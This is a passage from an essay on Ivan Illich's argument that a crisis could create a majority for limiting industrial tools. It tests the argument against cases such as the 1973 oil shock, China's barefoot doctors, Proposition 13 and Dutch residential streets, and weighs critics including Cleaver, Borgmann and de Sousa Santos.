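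California's ban was still in force in 2025. The United States had no permanent repository for high-level waste, and bills to exempt small reactors had failed. State policy did become more favorable to California's one remaining plant, Diablo Canyon, which the state had licensed before the ban. In 2022 legislators voted to let the plant run until 2030, five years longer than planned, largely to keep the electricity supply reliable while cutting carbon emissions. The ban's survival is good evidence that a legal limit can last for decades, but weaker evidence that a lasting limit is wise. Few legislators in 1976 were thinking about carbon dioxide, and the ban stayed in place after many people had changed their minds about the main danger.

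### Is procedure a neutral tool?

Mitcham reads Illich's whole book as an attack on the idea that tools are neutral. On this reading, good intentions cannot make just any tool convivial. Yet Illich argued that courts, which had served industry for generations, could now serve its opponents with their structure unchanged. A highway engineer could defend a road in the same way, by arguing that past misuse doesn't count against it.

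Illich can reply with his idea of a convivial tool, which is open to opposite purposes because people built it that way. A telephone works equally well for a salesman and for someone complaining about salesmen, whereas a motorway is no use to a person who wants to walk across it. A court that has to hear both sides is likewise open to both. Illich can therefore say that procedure is not neutral, because its structure favors people who want a hearing, and that he trusts it for that reason.

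If courts are tools, they have to pass the same test as other tools, and they do rather badly. The caller in Illich's telephone example needed only a coin, but a plaintiff usually needs a licensed lawyer and a lot of money, and each case takes up court time that someone else is waiting for. The rule that stopped the Sierra Club, which is also part of the procedure, favors people with a definite injury of their own, whereas a radical monopoly such as the car's may harm nearly everyone a little. Illich was right that opponents of a tool can use the courts, but he was too confident that misuse leaves the courts' structure intact, because the people in charge can change who gets to use them and for what.

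They can also open it up. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 let ordinary citizens sue polluters who broke emission limits, and let judges order the other side to pay their legal costs. In 1988 Ontario went further and made companies and public utilities seeking approval for large projects pay for their opponents' lawyers and experts. When Ontario Hydro, the provincial utility, sought approval for a plan that included new reactors, its opponents received more than 20 million Canadian dollars to argue against it. The utility withdrew the plan in 1993, mainly because demand for electricity had fallen. Ontario let the funding law expire in 1996, and opponents of later projects would have needed a majority in the legislature to restore it.

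## How a crisis could produce a majority for limits

In the last chapter of *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich argued that a majority for limits could form suddenly, after a shock, among people who agreed on little else. He did not think a majority would ever vote for limits out of principle.

Illich called it a myth that most voters would oppose limits, though people who want limits often assume it. Almost everyone in a rich country consumes destructively, but he denied that this made them a voting bloc. He described an ecologist who flies to a conference on pollution, an economist who tries to create jobs although he knows that efficiency destroys them, and a slum-dweller in Detroit who buys a color television on credit. These people have no common interest in growth, and no one has ever asked them to vote on it.

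Yet voters regularly punish governments when incomes fall, so politicians have some reason to fear a majority for growth. Illich could answer that someone who votes for higher pay has not voted for wider highways or longer schooling.

### From breakdown to choice

Illich expected the large systems of industrial society to fail together. Officials treat bad schools, slow traffic and expensive hospitals as separate problems, each with its own report, tax and program. When people disagree about which of two remedies to use, governments tend to try both. A debate over whether commuters need monorails or new satellite cities makes the growth of the city look inevitable. Illich thought these efforts were pushing all the major institutions past their second watersheds at about the same time.

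Some unforeseen event would then expose the failures, as the Wall Street crash of 1929 set off the Depression. Illich refused to guess what the event would be, but he expected it very soon. People would lose confidence in their institutions almost overnight, as they had in the Roman Church at the Reformation and in the monarchy during the French Revolution. He compared the change to eddies below a waterfall, which keep their places for many seasons until one more stone falls in and the whole pattern shifts permanently.

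The shock would also weaken the people in charge, who would need allies among groups they had excluded. Illich's examples were organized labor in the Depression and Black workers in the Second World War. The second example shows how much preparation matters. A. Philip Randolph had spent years organizing railroad porters before he threatened, in 1941, to lead a mass march of Black workers on Washington. President Roosevelt responded by banning discrimination in the defense industry. But Randolph's followers wanted jobs in the arms factories, and the unions of the 1930s wanted better pay. Both groups won a larger share of what industry produced, and neither tried to limit production.

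Illich distinguished a catastrophe from a *crisis*, which he defined as an occasion for choice. A catastrophe would become a crisis only if prepared groups could explain it in ordinary language, say what they wanted and what they could do without, and offer legal procedure as a way to decide. Otherwise, frightened people would probably let bureaucrats set the limits.

He did not want these groups to form a party. A disciplined party can take power when the question is who will control the tools, as Communists did in Eastern Europe, but Illich thought that merely managing the coming crisis would make the catastrophe irreversible. He also opposed an elite that preached against growth, because it would get people to accept a cap on output without changing the institutions behind it, and bureaucrats would gain the power to administer the cap. He predicted that a no-growth economy would control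 people by giving them jobs.

Yet Illich also wrote that a majority would need "new élites" to interpret events. These groups would differ from the elite he feared because they would have varied interests and would accept the outcome of a common procedure. These differences offer little protection, since whoever explains a disaster to a frightened public has considerable influence before anyone votes.

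### The school vote

Illich used schools to show how people with different grievances could form a majority. Some voters have no children and resent the school tax. Others think they pay more than people in the next district and get less for it. Some want to send their children to religious schools, and others oppose compulsory schooling because they think it harms children or encourages discrimination. They could outvote the schools' supporters, although they could never run a party together.

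Illich thought that in normal times their victory would only help the schools. A smaller and cheaper system would give people less to complain about, and so would survive with more legitimacy.

California came close to testing this in 1978, when about 65 percent of voters approved Proposition 13. The measure cut property tax revenue, a major source of funding for local schools, by more than half. Most of its supporters wanted lower taxes, not less schooling. The state replaced much of the lost money and took over most decisions about school funding. Ten years later, voters narrowly approved a constitutional amendment guaranteeing schools a minimum share of the state budget. The tax revolt had reduced local control over schools but not the public's attachment to them, much as Illich would have expected.

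He believed the same kind of vote could have the opposite effect if several institutions failed at once, because people would then judge industrial society as a whole. But he did not explain what would keep the voters together. A father who wants public money for a Catholic school and a mother who wants to abolish compulsory attendance can both vote to cut the budget, but they will disagree about what to do next. Illich could reply that they need to agree on only one limit at a time. That may be enough for schools, but inverting a whole society would take many such votes, each with a different majority.

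### China's barefoot doctors

Illich thought China had already proved that a major institution could be inverted suddenly. The change was quick, but it came from above. In June 1965 Mao Zedong complained that the Ministry of Health served only 15 percent of the population and told it to turn to the countryside. In September 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, the party press held up a commune near Shanghai as a model, and the program spread across the country. Red Guards were then attacking senior doctors as bourgeois, so a doctor who thought the training was too short could hardly have taken the objection to an impartial tribunal.

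The economist Harry Cleaver points out in *Industrialism or Capitalism?* that this undermines Illich's argument. Illich did not expect existing governments to build a convivial society, yet he never showed that the change in Chinese medicine came from outside the state. Cleaver adds that the barefoot doctors could equally be an example of a state that avoided spending on health and took over the villagers' own medical practices.

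The program still did a lot of good. By the mid-1970s there were well over a million barefoot doctors, who vaccinated people, treated common infections and taught hygiene in places where doctors had been rare. But the communes paid them, and when the government broke up the communes in the early 1980s, the share of villages with cooperative health insurance fell from about 90 percent to about 5 percent. In 1985 the ministry dropped the title "barefoot doctor". Those who passed an examination became "village doctors", and many of them lived on fees and the sale of medicines.

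The medical hierarchy had more or less absorbed the barefoot doctors as its lowest rank, as Illich had feared. The historian Xiaoping Fang argues in *Barefoot Doctors and Western Medicine in China* (2012) that they had contributed to this by getting villagers used to Western drugs. China's experience supports Illich's warning that an inversion needs a shared procedure to last more than it supports his claim that China had shown the way. He had hoped that two-thirds of mankind could still avoid the industrial age, but China became the world's largest manufacturer.

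### The oil shock

The next test came within months of the book's publication, as a sudden shock to traffic, Illich's favorite example. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States because it was supporting Israel in a war. By January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled, and American drivers were soon waiting in long lines for gasoline.

Congress responded with a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which President Nixon signed into law on January 2, 1974. States that refused to adopt it would lose federal highway money, and every state complied. Congress made the temporary limit permanent a year later.

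Road deaths fell from about 54,000 in 1973 to about 45,000 in 1974, partly because people drove less. The National Research Council, in *55: A Decade of Experience* (1984), credited the slower and more even speeds under the 55-mile-an-hour limit with saving 3,000 to 5,000 lives in the first year. The limit saved only about 2 percent of the fuel that highway vehicles used. The council also estimated that it added about a billion hours a year to travel time. The time Illich expected people to save depended on homes, shops and jobs moving closer together, which the limit did not bring about.

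Gallup polls in the late 1970s and early 1980s found that about three-quarters of Americans wanted to keep the limit, yet by the mid-1980s most drivers on rural interstates were breaking it. Congress let states raise the limit on those roads to 65 mph in 1987 and repealed the national limit in 1995. Lee Friedman and colleagues (2009) estimated that higher speed limits caused about 12,500 deaths over the next decade.

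The limit was crisis management rather than inversion, because its purpose was to keep an unchanged transport system running on less fuel. In November 1973 Nixon had also signed a law to speed up the Alaska oil pipeline and promised to make the country self-sufficient in energy by 1980. Americans drove 2 or 3 percent fewer miles in 1974, but by 1975 they were driving more than before the embargo. Illich could fairly say that the shock was not deep enough, since most people kept their faith in schools, hospitals and even cars. Still, the people who wanted a society with fewer cars had no program ready when the shock came, while officials had one.

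### Who makes the crisis?

Cleaver thinks Illich was wrong about the cause of the trouble. He is an autonomist Marxist, who looks for change in what workers and other subordinate people do for themselves rather than in parties or governments. He defines capitalism as a system that makes people work endlessly, whoever owns the factories. Landowners exploited sharecroppers in the American South after the Civil War without advanced machinery, so a society could limit its tools and still force people to work. Illich wrote that things get produced because they can be. Cleaver replies that companies make only what they can control and sell at a profit.

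Illich could accept much of this, since he also opposed forced labor, but Cleaver's objection to the crisis argument is harder to answer. Cleaver complains that Illich predicts a collapse and calls for an educated elite to interpret it, but doesn't explain who would bring about the change. Illich asked how sudden change can bring excluded groups to power, while Cleaver also wants to know how those groups create that change through their own struggles. Randolph's case supports Cleaver, because the war gave Black workers an opportunity, but Roosevelt acted only when they threatened to march.

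Cleaver's history supports Illich's best reply to him. Cleaver writes that American workers in the 1930s won social security and rising wages, and that business then learned to turn their demands into consumer spending. People can therefore struggle successfully and end up more dependent on industrial products. Cleaver better explains where political pressure comes from, but Illich was right that people can win higher wages and benefits without limiting industrial tools.

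The Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos (2026), in *Ivan Illich and I*, describes a friendlier disagreement from the left. He worked with Illich between 1971 and 1974, and Illich added de Sousa Santos's long commentary on *Energy and Equity* to several editions of the book, including the 1975 Portuguese one. Illich called him too much of a Marxist. When Illich debated school reform with the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, de Sousa Santos took Freire's side. Portugal was then a dictatorship, and people there were fighting for universal education as part of the fight for democracy. He could not accept that they should do away with schools just because schools could not educate everyone.

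In April 1974 army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship, and its institutions lost their authority almost overnight. A year later about nine in ten registered voters elected an assembly to write a constitution. Portugal had the sudden collapse, the newly powerful groups and the formal procedure that Illich had asked for, but the assembly made basic schooling universal, compulsory and free.

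Illich could answer that this was a crisis within industrial society, and that a country where about a quarter of the people could not read had not yet suffered from too much schooling. That answer is reasonable for Portugal, but he could say something similar about any crisis in which people chose growth. If he did, no event could count against his theory.

In his centenary essay, de Sousa Santos calls Illich one of the most radical and creative thinkers of his time and a forerunner of the environmental and degrowth movements. He also writes that the right later appropriated some of Illich's ideas, especially on education. The school vote always carried this danger, because if a coalition wins with the help of people who only want lower taxes, those people may then decide what happens next.

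### Reform without a crash

The philosopher Albert Borgmann did not expect a crisis to reform technology. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), he argued that technological societies are quite stable, partly because they can treat a shortage as one more technical problem. He put his hope in "focal things and practices", such as a family meal, a musical instrument or a long run, which take skill and attention and bring people together. Unlike central heating, a wood stove gives a household work to share and a place to gather. Borgmann thought people should begin with what they already care about, speak openly about it, and then ask for politics that make room for it.

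The American response to the oil shock supports Borgmann's view of shortages. But Illich could reply that private choices cannot protect everything people care about. A family can decide to eat dinner together, but it cannot by itself make the street safe enough for children to play in.

Dutch parents took up this problem in the early 1970s. Traffic had killed more than 400 children in the Netherlands in 1971, and a group called Stop de Kindermoord ("Stop the Child Murder") began to campaign for safer streets. When Arab oil producers embargoed the Netherlands, the government banned most driving on Sundays for about two months, which let people see their streets without cars. In 1976 the country gave legal status to the *woonerf*, a residential street where people may walk and play across the full width and drivers must go at walking pace, well below Illich's 15 miles an hour.

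Delft had built streets like this before the embargo, so the crisis did not create the idea. The parents' concern for their children probably mattered more, as Borgmann would expect. But the campaigners were already organized when the embargo began, and they wanted something voters could picture. This is the closest of these cases to Illich's mechanism, although it changed particular streets and the Netherlands still had many motorways.

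### From tools to systems

According to Cayley, Illich believed in the early 1970s that the world had reached a now-or-never moment for setting limits. Cayley writes that politics did not change direction afterward and that technology remains largely exempt from political control. This is a little too sweeping, given California's ban on new nuclear plants and the Dutch streets, but no country has inverted its major institutions as Illich hoped.

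In "Three Dimensions of Public Choice", an essay from the later 1970s, Illich tried to explain why the desire for limits was so hard to see in ordinary politics. He proposed adding two axes to the usual one between left and right. The second axis would show whether people chose tools they could use freely or tools that made them dependent. The third would run from the satisfaction of having things to the satisfaction of doing them. Two parties that argue over whether hospitals should be public or private are far apart on the first axis but may agree on the other two. A voter who would rather have help nursing her mother at home has no obvious party to choose. The three axes explain more than the myth of a growth majority does, because they show how a wish for limits could be common without affecting elections.

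Later still, Illich came to doubt that "tool" was the right word. *Ivan Illich on deschooling, conviviality, and systems* quotes his phrase for the change, "the passage from an age of instrumentality to an age of systems", from his book *In the Vineyard of the Text* (1993). A tool is separate from the person who uses it, so a carpenter can put down a hammer and decide whether to pick it up again. But Illich thought the user of a system becomes part of it. For example, a driver who follows a navigation app also supplies data that the app uses to direct other drivers.

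If he was right, political inversion has a serious problem. In 1973 he had counted on citizens who could stand back from their tools after a shock and say what they wanted from them. People who have learned to see themselves as parts of a system may instead respond to its failure by asking someone to repair it. But his later view seems too pessimistic. In 2024 Australia's parliament voted to keep children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms, which are clearly systems in his sense. Whether or not the law was wise, parents and legislators could still judge such a system from outside and vote to limit it.

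Illich's own hopes moved away from politics. In the early 1990s he still declined to see the times as an apocalypse, telling Cayley he would "rather stay in history". Cayley, in *Ivan Illich*, recalls his surprise when Illich said five years later that the present epoch might be "quite close to the end of the world". By then Illich traced modern institutions to a corruption of Christianity that no legislature could reverse, in which the Church had turned charity from a personal act into a planned service. He told Cayley that the only way he knew to transform people was to enjoy being alive and encourage others to do the same. He said he meant only the people he could touch and come close to.
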